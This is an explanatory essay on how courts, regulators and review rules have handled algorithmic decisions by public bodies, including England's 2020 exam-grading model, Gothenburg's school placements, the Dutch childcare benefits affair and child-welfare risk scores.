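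A court will also set aside an irrational decision, but only if no reasonable authority could have made it. In *Johnson* (2020), four single mothers met this test in a case about universal credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. The amount depends on the wages paid in each monthly assessment period. The mothers were paid around the end of the month, and when a weekend or bank holiday moved payday, the system counted two months' wages in one period and none in the next. Working parents can earn a fixed amount in each period before the benefit starts to fall, and the mothers lost that allowance when the system counted no wages. One of them, Danielle Johnson, lost about £500 a year. The government argued that changing the automated system would be expensive and complicated. The Court of Appeal held that no reasonable minister would have left the problem unsolved.

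English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes do, and judges often require reasons when a decision is serious or puzzling. If a council tells parents that their son lives 2.9 miles from school, they can check the distance by walking the route with a phone. They can't tell whether the program measured to the right gate if the council says only that he is "not eligible under policy".

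Discrimination can be direct, when an authority treats someone worse because of race, disability or another protected characteristic. It can also be indirect, when a rule that applies to everyone puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good justification. For example, a program that rejects any address missing from a commercial database would refuse many children who live on Traveller sites, even if the council had never considered Travellers.

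British public bodies must also consider equality before they act. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty because the force never took reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The judges did not accept the manufacturer's secrecy about its training data as an excuse. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased, which helps families who have no access to an agency's data.

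### England's 2020 exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, then issued a direction to Ofqual, England's exams regulator, that grades should follow a similar profile to those of earlier years. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains how it tried to do this.

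Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil in each subject and ranked the pupils in order. Ofqual trusted the rankings more, because research suggests people are better at comparing pupils than at predicting their marks. The teachers' grades were generous. Accepting them would have raised the share of A-levels (the exams that decide university places) graded A* from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent, and the share graded B or higher from 51.1 percent to about 65 percent. Ofqual also worried that pupils at schools with cautious teachers would unfairly lose out to pupils at schools with optimistic ones.

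For larger classes, Ofqual discarded the teachers' grades but kept the ranking of pupils. It predicted how many pupils at each school should get each grade, mainly from the school's results in previous years, and assigned the grades in rank order.

Leila, an invented pupil in a chemistry class of 20, is the best her teachers have had in years. In the previous three years, nobody at the school got an A*. Over that period, 10 percent of its chemistry pupils got an A, 25 percent a B, 35 percent a C, 20 percent a D and 10 percent an E. For a class of 20, that means two As, five Bs, seven Cs, four Ds and two Es.

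| Rank in class | Teachers' grade | Calculated grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Leila) | A* | A |
| 2 | A | A |
| 3–4 | A | B |
| 5–7 | B | B |
| 8–11 | B | C |
| 12–14 | C | C |
| 15–17 | C | D |
| 18 | D | D |
| 19–20 | D | E |

The model lowers 12 of the 20 grades. Leila can't get an A* because none is available, and the two pupils at the bottom get an E because the model must assign two.

Ofqual did adjust for a class that was stronger than its predecessors. In simplified form, the predicted share of pupils at a grade was C + r × (q − p). C is the school's past share at that grade, q is the share one would expect to reach it given this year's pupils' earlier exam results, p is the same expected share for the school's previous classes, and r is the fraction of pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could find. Suppose that Leila's excellent results at 16 help to raise the expected share of A*s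 from 3 percent to 4 percent, and that r is 0.9. Her school's past share of A*s is 0, so the predicted share is 0 + 0.9 × 1, or 0.9 percent. In a class of 20 that is less than a fifth of a pupil. The formula spreads the credit for her results over the whole class, so Leila still gets an A.

Leila might have kept her A* if she had taken Latin. Ofqual accepted that no statistical model works for very small groups, so schools with few entries in a subject kept their teachers' grades, and schools with slightly more got a mixture of teachers' and model grades. About 72 percent of the schools and colleges entering pupils for A-level Latin counted as small in this sense, but only 9 percent of those entering pupils for mathematics did. Private schools gained most from the exception because they tend to have smaller classes and teach more minority subjects.

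When the results came out on 13 August, the model had lowered about 39 percent of A-level grades in England, nearly all by one grade. Ofqual reported that in tests on 2019 data, the model had come within one grade of the true result for more than 90 percent of pupils in 51 of 55 subjects. But one grade often decides whether a pupil gets or loses a university place. Teachers had also not ranked pupils in 2019, so Ofqual had to rank them by their actual exam results, which made the tests easier than the real task.

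Ofqual had consulted the public in the spring and received more than 12,500 responses. Respondents could comment on the principle of adjusting grades, but not on the formula. In a *Letter to heads of centre* (2020), Ofqual told schools that it would publish the precise details of the model on results days.

Campaign groups prepared legal challenges within days. Foxglove, which litigates about technology, supported Curtis Parfitt-Ford, a London pupil, and the Good Law Project backed several others. Critics argued first that Ofqual had exceeded its powers. The 2009 act that governs Ofqual requires grades to be a reliable indication of a pupil's knowledge, skills and understanding, and Leila's A largely reflects what other people knew in 2018. Ofqual could reply that the same act requires grades to be comparable from year to year and tells it to have regard to ministers' policy.

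Those alleging discrimination argued that able pupils from poorer and minority families were more likely to attend schools with weak past results. Ofqual replied that it had compared results between groups and found no evidence of bias. This might not have settled the matter in court, since group averages can look normal even if the model is consistently unfair to the best pupils in weak schools.

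Parfitt-Ford's lawyers also relied on Article 22 of the GDPR, the European rule on solely automated decisions, which still applied in Britain at the time. Ofqual argued that the decisions were not automated because teachers had ranked the pupils and exam board staff were involved. Leila's teachers ranked her first, but neither they nor the exam board could have used that ranking to give her an A*.

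The system's rigidity was probably its weakest point in law. Pupils could not appeal against their rank, and schools could appeal only on narrow grounds, such as the use of wrong data. Williamson promised on 12 August that pupils could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual published its criteria for these appeals three days later and suspended them within hours.

On 17 August 2020 the government and Ofqual stopped relying on the calculated grades alone, and no court ever ruled on the model. Pupils received the teachers' grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

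### Ireland: a challenge to leaving school history out

Ireland had planned a similar system for its Leaving Certificate, the exam at the end of secondary school. On 1 September 2020, two weeks after the English reversal, the Irish government endorsed the education minister's decision to remove schools' past results from the calculation. The education department still adjusted teachers' marks to fit a national pattern.

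Freddie Sherry, a pupil at Belvedere College, a private school in Dublin with strong past results, complained about the omission. His teachers' estimates would have given him 542 points for university admission, but the adjusted grades gave him 487, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Legal Challenge Begins Into Leaving Cert Calculated Grading Process*. He missed the course he wanted. His lawyers argued that the minister had promised accurate grades comparable with those of other years, and had "jettisoned" that commitment. A court can sometimes hold a public body to a clear promise under the doctrine of legitimate expectation.

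The High Court heard *Sherry v. Minister for Education* (2021) over about five weeks. The Irish Times' *High Court judge dismisses lead challenge over Leaving Cert calculated grades process* reported that the outcome affected more than 60 other challenges. Mr Justice Meenan ruled that the minister's decision to leave out past results was not unlawful, arbitrary, unfair or irrational. Irish Legal News' *Student fails to overturn calculated grades from the 2020 Leaving Certificate* explains that the minister had discretion over whether to include those results, and that Sherry had no legitimate expectation that she would.

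English pupils had argued that it was unlawful to use a school's history, while Sherry argued that it was unlawful to leave it out. Both governments could have won under the irrationality test, because a judge must accept any formula that a reasonable minister could have chosen, even if the judge thinks another is clearly better. The English pupils' arguments about the 2009 act and about appeals were therefore stronger than their argument that the grades were unreasonable.

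Another Irish pupil, Elijah Burke, succeeded by relying on constitutional rights. His mother taught him at home, and the minister had excluded home-schooled pupils from calculated grades. The minister argued that judges could intervene only if she had shown "clear disregard" for the constitution. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument and found the exclusion disproportionate, according to Irish Legal News' *Minister for Education loses appeal against providing calculated grades for home-schooled students*. The Supreme Court also ruled for Burke in *Burke v The Minister for Education* (2022), in a judgment by Chief Justice O'Donnell. Judges were much less deferential about who could receive a grade than about the formula for calculating it.

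Pupils may also have a remedy outside the courts. In 2020, Norway's data protection authority issued a draft ruling against the International Baccalaureate, which awards a private diploma and had also calculated grades without exams. Nanovic Institute's *Ireland's Calculated Grades* reports that the authority found the processing unfair, inaccurate and obscure, and concluded that Norwegian pupils' grades could not stand. A regulator applying the GDPR's accuracy requirement can ask whether a grade is right for the pupil, which Meenan did not have to decide.

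### Gothenburg's school places

On 30 April 2020, parents in Gothenburg, Sweden, found out which schools their children would attend in the autumn. The city had used software to assign the places, for the first time, and had set it to measure the distance between home and school in a straight line. A wide river runs through Gothenburg, so hundreds of children got places on the opposite bank, some an hour's journey away.

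Swedish law gives children a place at the school their parents choose unless this would deprive another child of a place at a school near home, and a city that ranks children by distance must use the walking or cycling route. Göteborgs Stad's press release *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (2020) confirms that Gothenburg's own rules required the same, and it includes an apology from an official. The process covered about 12,000 children. Of those whose parents made a choice, 13 percent got none of the schools they asked for, up from 4 percent the year before, even though parents could now list five schools instead of three.

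A single wrong measurement could affect several children. Suppose one place remains at a school. Elsa lives 900 metres away across the water, or five kilometres by the nearest bridge, and Omar lives 1,200 metres away on the school's side. The software measures in a straight line and gives the place to Elsa, who doesn't want it. Omar then takes a place at another school that should have gone to a third child, who has to go elsewhere. The third child's parents see an odd result that they can't explain from their own address or list of choices.

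Charlotta Kronblad, a former lawyer who researches digital technology at the University of Gothenburg, had a son among the misplaced children. She sued the city that May. She asked the administrative court to review the legality of the code, rather than to give her son a better school, so that the city would have to redo every placement if she won. She describes what happened next in *Algorithmic Rule*, edited by Vinge and Fjaestad (2025). She is not a neutral witness, but the city's auditors later supported her on the main facts.

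Kronblad argued that the city had fully automated the decisions, which Swedish law did not allow cities to do until July 2022, and that the software used the wrong distance and neglected parents' choices. She had sent the city about 20 emails asking for the code but never received it, so she worked backwards from a list of the placements to show what the code must have done. The city answered that the software was only decision support, but offered no evidence.

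The court put the burden of proof on Kronblad, who had to "disprove the claims of the authority", and her analysis of the placements was not enough. Swedish administrative courts have a duty to investigate, so the judges could have ordered the city to produce the code, but they did not. A court of appeal refused to hear the case. While her application to the Supreme Administrative Court was pending, the auditors published their report, and she submitted it as new evidence. That court refused permission to appeal without giving reasons.

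The auditors found that the school authority had ignored warnings from headteachers and the software's developers about straight-line distances, and had entered wrong addresses for some schools. Staff had only spot-checked the placements before sending them out, partly because the authority feared that staff would be tempted to change individual decisions. The person who formally made the decisions had not seen the placements. The auditors gave the city's school board their most serious grade of criticism but still recommended that the council discharge it from liability, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad* (2021).

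On those facts, the city would probably have lost on two of the English grounds, because it measured distance in a way the law did not allow and let software take decisions that only officials could take. Kronblad lost because the burden of proof was on the person challenging the decisions. A city could not function if every disappointed parent could make it prove that its decisions were lawful. But Kronblad had brought detailed evidence that something was wrong, and the city could have answered it by producing one file. In such a case it makes sense for the burden to shift to the side that holds the code. Kronblad says Swedish courts already do this in other disputes where only one party has the evidence.

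In *This is a complaint about bureaucratic smokeblowing, not AI*, the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, blamed a local authority "being dingbats". That is a fair account of the cause, and Kronblad herself stresses that the software was simple and contained no AI. But if an official had used a ruler and a map to assign her son to a school, she could have called that official as a witness.

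The city offered new places to about 450 children whose schools were more than eight kilometres away, and for younger pupils it also looked for families who had not appealed. An outside review then found that parents, managers and politicians had put improper pressure on individual case officers, and that changing instructions had led to unequal treatment, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020). The reviewers found no child in their sample who had gained a place that way. In an article for the European think tank FEPS (2025), Kronblad counts about 700 children who spent their whole lower secondary education at the wrong school.

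### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the courts heard families' cases over childcare benefits, and for years they sided with the government. The state pays a large part of the cost of nurseries and childminders. The tax authority pays this benefit in advance and checks later whether the family was entitled to it. Between roughly 2005 and 2019, it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far more than was fair.

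From 2013 the authority used a predictive risk model to choose which applications to check. Johan Hirschfeldt, a Swedish judge who describes the affair in Vinge and Fjaestad's book, explains that the model was trained on earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. The more an application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher it scored. Foreign citizenship was one of several dozen indicators and raised the score. Officials then examined the high-scoring applications by hand, but the system did not show them why it had selected a family.

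Officials, not the model, stopped payments and worked out what families owed, and many of the families came to their attention by other means. A separate team investigated childminding agencies that it suspected of fraud and stopped the benefit for all of an agency's clients at once, without establishing what each parent had done. Hirschfeldt quotes the assumption behind the mass recoveries that 80 percent of applications were wrong. Officials also asked parents for documents without saying what was missing, and refused payment plans to people they had labelled as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders.

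The debts were so large because of how officials and judges read the law. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The state pays €10,000 and she has to pay the other €2,000, but she can document only €1,700 of that. The missing €300 is 2.5 percent of the total cost, so a proportionate rule would have reduced her benefit by 2.5 percent, or €250. The tax authority reclaimed the whole €10,000, because it held that a parent who had not paid her full share had no right to any benefit.

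The judicial division of the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld this all-or-nothing reading for years. It believed that the statute left officials no discretion and so gave judges nothing to weigh against the hardship to the family. The division also valued consistency, and it overturned lower court rulings in favour of parents. Judges saw one family's file at a time, and the tax authority sometimes left out documents that would have helped the parent. The Dutch constitution bars courts from striking down an act of parliament as unconstitutional, which made it harder to challenge the statute itself.

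In October 2019 the division changed its interpretation of the provisions, though Parliament had not amended them in the meantime. It now held that parents who had paid part of their share kept a right to part of the benefit, and that officials could reclaim less than the full amount if full repayment would be disproportionate. The division later admitted that it had kept to the strict reading for too long, and its president apologised.

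A Dutch parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, including in the risk model.

If the tax authority had picked families to check by lottery, nobody could have accused it of choosing them by nationality, but the mother in the example would still have owed €10,000. If the courts had read the law proportionately from the start, a foreign mother would still have faced discrimination, because she was more likely to be checked than a Dutch mother, but she would have owed €250. The model therefore had a large effect on who suffered, at least among the families it selected, but little effect on how badly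 they suffered, and an order to switch it off would not have changed their debts.

Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, first counted 1,115 children of affected parents who had been in out-of-home care between 2015 and 2020, and its later counts were higher. In November 2022 it compared affected families with similar ones and found no sign that the affair had made child protection measures more likely, although many people had taken the figures to mean that the debts had led to children being removed. The affected families had already had more contact with child protection than the average family. Because the comparison gives an average, it can't rule out that debt was the deciding factor for some children. It also doesn't measure what the others lost by growing up in a family that owed the state tens of thousands of euros. Parliament later approved payments of €2,000 to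 €10,000 to each affected child, depending on age.

### Explanations and source code

Kronblad and the Dutch parents had to challenge a system they could not inspect. Two European judgments from 2025 would help people in their position, in different ways.

A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because a credit agency's software rated her a poor risk. She used her right under Article 15 of the GDPR to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that the agency had to explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If the agency claimed a trade secret,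 it had to show the secret to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see. Austrian law could not automatically deny her access because a trade secret was involved.

The Spanish case concerned BOSCO, a government program that checks whether people, including poor households and large families, qualify for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, an organisation that campaigns for open government, found that BOSCO was refusing people who were entitled to the discount, and asked for the source code. The government cited copyright and security, and two courts agreed. In September 2025 the Spanish Supreme Court reversed them and ordered disclosure. It held that neither copyright nor security was an absolute interest, and that the public has a strong claim to know how a state program decides on people's social rights.

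| | *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | BOSCO |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | The person the decision is about | Any member of the public |
| Legal basis | Data protection law | Freedom of information law |
| What they get | An explanation of their own result | The source code |
| Must the decision be automated? | Yes | No |

An explanation of the first kind would have exposed Gothenburg's mistake at once. If the city had told parents that it had ranked their child by a straight-line distance of 1,200 metres, anyone who knew the river crossing would have seen the problem. But the city would have replied that its software was only decision support, and the right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions. Kronblad would have avoided that argument by asking for the code under a rule like the Spanish one. With the code, she could also have met the burden of proof for every child in the city,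 not just her own.

Disclosing source code has limits. It would not have revealed the wrong school addresses, which were in the data. In a model that learns from past cases, such as the Dutch one, the learned weights largely determine the result, and a court would have to order the agency to disclose those separately. The Spanish state owned BOSCO, but a court might give more weight to copyright if a private company had written the program and sold it to many governments. The rule that did most harm to Dutch parents was already public in the Council of State's judgments.

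## What makes human review meaningful

A person with a map and permission to change the list could have corrected Gothenburg's school places before any parent saw them. The city's spot checks did not prevent the mistake. When critics object to an agency's software, the agency often replies that a person checks the output. How much protection that gives depends on the conditions in which the person works. A hotline worker who reviews Maya's score of 9 needs to:

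1. understand what the score predicts and what goes into it;
2. know things about the family that the model does not;
3. have time to think about them;
4. be free to disregard the score without a penalty.

A fifth condition, and the easiest for outsiders to check, is that the worker must sometimes disregard the score. A worker who has agreed with every score for three years either has a perfect model or is not reviewing the scores. Frequent disagreement alone proves little, because a worker who decided by coin toss would disagree about half the time.

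### What caseworkers know about a score

Officials' conversations about risk scores are rarely recorded, but the child welfare agency in Douglas County, Colorado, filmed the meetings at which teams of caseworkers decide which reports to investigate. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings, covering 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen some teams to see a score from 1 to 20 for a child's risk of removal from home within two years. These teams looked at the score only after they had discussed the report and reached a view.

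The caseworkers had three hours of training, but some admitted that they had not read the materials or did not know which records the model used. Some assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, although this model did not use criminal records. A reviewer who makes that mistake may dismiss a score of 19 because they think it reflects a father's old conviction, when it actually reflects several earlier reports about the child.

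Teams never questioned a score that matched their own view. When a score didn't match, they usually found fault with the model, saying for instance that it relied too much on old history or left out the latest report. The model did leave out the latest report. Teams had little use for scores in the middle of the range, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that a score had changed. In both cases, the team had planned to dismiss a report until they saw its high score (16 in one case and 20 in the other). Overall, there was no significant relationship between the score and the decision.

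These teams clearly questioned the software's scores, but nobody was likely to notice a wrong score that matched the team's first impression. The transcripts come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and people may behave differently on camera.

### Correcting a miscalculated score

A reviewer needs information beyond the score to correct it. A software fault in Allegheny County accidentally tested how well screeners correct scores. After the county introduced its tool, the software miscalculated some of the model's inputs, often as zero, so some of the scores screeners saw were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with those the screeners had seen.

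The software labelled reports with the highest scores as "mandatory" to investigate, although a supervisor could approve a dismissal. Screeners investigated 66 percent of the reports with this label, and 57 percent of those that had it by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, and about 30 percent of the others. These choices look sensible in hindsight, because after investigating, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

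De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. The screeners could still open the original records, where the information was correct, and they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. That experience will be lost as staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, another study of hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool arrived.

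The Allegheny study counted a score as wrong only if it differed from what the model would have produced with the right inputs. If the model overstates the danger from a mother's depression, the recalculated score does too, so the study cannot show whether screeners would notice. The 57 percent also doesn't measure blind obedience, since some of those families will have needed an investigation for other reasons.

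### The cost of ten minutes

Suppose a county receives 15,000 reports a year and wants a screener to spend ten minutes on each. That takes 2,500 hours, about a year's work for one and a half people. At $50 an hour, it costs $125,000, or a little over $8 per report.

The Douglas County teams took slightly longer, averaging 12.15 minutes per report. At that pace, 15,000 reports would take about 3,040 hours of meetings, or about 15,200 hours of staff time if five people attended each meeting. Review times ranged from one minute, for a report that was plainly too minor, to 40 minutes.

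The county could use its 2,500 hours better by letting screeners finish the clear reports quickly. If they spent four minutes on each of 10,000 clear reports, they would have 22 minutes for each of the other 5,000. But the county could instead cut every review to two minutes and save 2,000 hours a year. Screeners would still formally review every score, but they would have time only to read it and agree, and rarely to open the records that helped Allegheny's screeners recognise wrong scores.

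### Permission to disagree

In the period that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, an Allegheny screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report with one of the highest scores, but not to investigate it. There is a good argument for making people explain why they are dismissing a serious warning. But a busy screener may decide that the extra step isn't worth the effort.

Even without a formal rule, screeners may fear blame. If a screener dismisses a report that scored 19 and the child dies, an inquiry will find the score in the file, but few people will ever hear about it if the screener sends an investigator to a blameless family. One Douglas County team worried that a supervisor might overturn its decision to dismiss a report "because of the score".

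An agency can also withhold the score from staff who don't need it, as Allegheny County Department of Human Services says it does with investigators. A caseworker visiting Maya's home would then form a view of it without knowing about the score of 9, and so wouldn't defer to it or try to explain it away.

### Whether review makes children safer

Staff can disregard a score for bad reasons as well as good ones, so counting how often they do it is not enough. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, examined whether Allegheny's screeners made fairer decisions than the tool would have made alone. They compared the screeners' actual decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool rated as high risk.

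According to the team's *Extended Analysis*, which uses the county's corrected data, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 17.9 percentage points in the imaginary county. The real screeners investigated 50.2 percent of Black children and 43.1 percent of white children, a gap of 7.1 points. In a blog post about the study, the research group GroupLens (2022) describes one screener who read criminal and medical records only for evidence of drug abuse. The screener said that a prison sentence from ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

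But the gap had been 7.8 points before the county had the tool, so it hardly changed. Screeners seem to have stopped the tool from widening the gap, without making the hotline much fairer than before. The study also doesn't establish whether screeners or the tool made more accurate decisions, because the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate in the first analysis but 2 points less accurate with the corrected data.

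Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills measured harm to children more directly in a trial reported in *Better Together?*. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly assigned families in another large Colorado county to two groups, and teams could see a risk score for only one group. The researchers used hospital records from across the state to find out what happened to the 4,681 children in the trial.

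Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100. An index combining six types of hospital visit also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations, which just meets the usual threshold for statistical significance. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six types of visit in advance, but not the index. Visits that doctors had recorded as maltreatment were too rare to support a conclusion.

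The teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated about as many families with it as without it, and did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Grimon and Mills believe the score summed up a family's history, which left the teams more attention for what the caller had just said. Notes from the meetings support this explanation. It is still surprising that a risk score would protect children without leading to more investigations of those at highest risk, and I would want to see the result repeated before relying on it. Earlier versions of the paper also reported a highly significant reduction in inequalities between groups of children, but Grimon and Mills have since found an error in that test, and the corrected reductions could be due to chance.

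Officials in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, appear to have acted on the scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals there over 14 months. When the supervisors who decide which cases need closer scrutiny could see a score, children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to enter foster care or receive services, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial gaps had widened.

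Fewer reports are weaker evidence of safety than fewer injuries. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parent whom a teacher might have reported, so placements could reduce reports even if some of the children would have been safe at home and were harmed by the separation.

The five studies measured different things, so one cannot simply count how many favour human review.

| Study | Did staff follow the score? | Did they correct it? | Were children safer? |
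|---|---|---|---|
| *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* | Partly | Often, when the software had miscalculated it | Not measured |
| Cheng and colleagues | Partly | Their decisions had a smaller racial gap than the tool's | Not measured |
| Eiermann and colleagues | Rarely | Not measured | Not measured |
| *Better Together?* | No clear sign of it | Not measured directly | Probably, judging by hospital visits |
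| Baron and colleagues | Yes, for the highest-risk children | Not measured | Possibly, judging by later reports |

### The death of a girl in Mie

A reviewer can also trust a low score too readily. In May 2023 a four-year-old girl died in Tsu, in Japan's Mie prefecture, and police arrested her mother the following month. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the prefecture had based its decision not to take the girl into temporary custody on an AI assessment. The prefecture had introduced the system in 2020, using data from about 13,000 past cases. According to Fox News, the system gave a score of 39 percent, and the mother had also seemed willing to accept advice from child guidance experts.

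The 39 percent showed how often officials had taken children into custody in previous cases, not the girl's chance of coming to harm. It is hard to say whether 39 percent was even low without knowing how often officials usually took custody. It would be a warning if they did so in 10 percent of cases and reassuring if they did so in 60 percent. Under a prefectural ordinance revised in 2020, officials were to take a child into custody without hesitation if the child's safety required it, according to Mie Prefecture's annual report on child abuse.

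The official inquiry published its report, Mie Prefecture's *三重県児童虐待死亡事例等検証委員会報告書*, on March 29, 2024. According to a headline from the broadcaster TBS News Dig, it concluded that the child guidance centre had failed to assess the risk of abuse properly. That could describe officials who relied too heavily on the software's 39 percent figure, or officials who misjudged a cooperative mother without any help from software. I would therefore treat the death as a possible but unproven case of over-reliance.

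Review rules tend not to address scores that are too low. Under Allegheny's early rule, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a high score, but no one had to double-check a low one.

### Europe's rule and Colorado's

From December 2027, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 26, schools and agencies that use these systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

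Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines "meaningful human review" in more detail. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, to replace a broader 2024 AI law. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

| Condition | EU AI Act | Colorado |
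|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The system's capacities and limits, and how to interpret its output | The output's intended use, its limits and the main factors behind it |
| Other information | Not specified | Reviewers must consider relevant primary evidence that is available |
| Time | Not specified | Not specified |
| Freedom to depart | Reviewers must be able to disregard or reverse the output | Reviewers must have authority to change the decision |
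| Departing in practice | Reviewers must be able to stay aware of the risk of over-reliance | Reviewers must not "default to the system output" |

Neither law sets a minimum time for a review, although a court might read one into Europe's duty to provide the necessary support. Colorado's requirement to consider primary evidence is valuable because it would rule out reviews based only on the score. Unlike Article 14, the Colorado act gives a family the right to have someone look at its case again, on request, after an adverse outcome. But the right applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which is a strange test for a benefits office. People can ask to have wrong facts about them corrected, but not a prediction or score.

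The act covers decisions about education and about "essential government services and public benefits". Its duties fall on a "person doing business in Colorado", but it does not specify whether that includes public bodies. Some provisions suggest that it does. For instance, a school can comply through a "district complaint or appeal process", which would be an odd option if school districts were exempt. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists the education provisions among the act's accommodations for particular sectors. Public schools and benefits offices are therefore probably covered, but the attorney general or a court may have to confirm this.

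Medicaid is probably an exception, because the act exempts most decisions by organisations subject to federal health privacy law, and that law treats Medicaid as a health plan. If so, a Colorado family in the same situation as DiJuana Davis, whose children lost their insurance in Tennessee, could not use the new right. The act also excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer.

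The act does not mention child protection screening. An investigation is hard to describe as the denial of a service, so Maya's mother would probably have no right to a review of the score of 9. The act fits somewhat better when the hotline dismisses a report, since the child has arguably been refused an essential government service. But nobody is likely to request a review in that case, because families often don't know that anyone has reported them.

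Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. If a violation can be corrected, the attorney general must usually give the organisation 60 days to do so before taking action. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of a full-time employee.

### Every case, appeals or the whole system

Article 14 mainly covers supervising a system while people use it, whereas the Colorado right is a form of appeal. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes correcting single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which people look at results across many cases and may redesign the system. The choice between these methods affects which mistakes an agency is likely to find.

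| Mistake | Review of every case | Appeal on request | Monitoring of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software merges the records of two men with the same name | Yes, if the reviewer opens the original records | Yes, if the father learns what the record says | Only if the agency checks records or such mix-ups are common |
| A summary leaves out a grandmother who looks after the child | Yes, if the reviewer reads the file | Yes, if the mother sees the summary | Only if the agency compares summaries with files |
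| A school program measures distance straight across a river | Yes, if the reviewer checks the route | Yes, but for one child at a time | Yes |
| A model overstates the risk from parents with psychiatric records | Unlikely, because each score seems plausible | Unlikely, for the same reason | Yes, if the agency has a reliable measure of harm |
| A hotline dismisses a report about a child in danger | Yes, if the reviewer also examines low scores | Almost never | Yes, but often after the harm |

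Appeals take little staff time because few people make them. If 2 percent of 15,000 families appealed and each appeal took an hour, the county would spend 300 hours a year, whereas reviewing every report for ten minutes would take 2,500. But families appeal only if they received a letter, understood it and had time to respond.

Monitoring can also take fairly little time, since a random sample is enough to reveal a common fault. Spending an hour on each of 500 reports would take a fifth of the time needed to spend ten minutes on every report, and an hour is long enough to find mistakes that a ten-minute review would miss. But affected families outside the sample would get no help until the county had corrected the fault and gone back to their cases, which may be too late for a family about to lose a child.

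### Two objections to relying on human review

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers several possible justifications, including accuracy, the chance to take part and receive reasons, and individual treatment, and finds that none supports a general right. Human officials also make mistakes and act on prejudice, and they cannot always explain their real reasons. Huq would usually prefer a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". A model is well calibrated if the risks it predicts match how often the event happens. For example, the event should happen to about 30 in 100 of the families given a 30 percent risk.

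This is persuasive for a decision such as measuring the distance to a school, where most parents care more about getting the right answer than about whether a human produced it. It is less persuasive for a child-protection hotline. A model that predicts which children will be removed from home can be perfectly calibrated and still produce high risk scores that reflect the agency's past prejudices rather than danger to the child. Calibration also would not have helped the girl whose family lost a benefit while she was in hospital, because she needed an exception to the rule, not a more accurate calculation.

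In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defended human judgment on the ground that, in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. A hotline worker with children could be the subject of a later call, but software could not. The argument is strongest when the state is deciding whether someone is a fit parent. It justifies leaving that decision to a person who makes more mistakes than software only if the value of being judged by an equal outweighs the additional harm to children.

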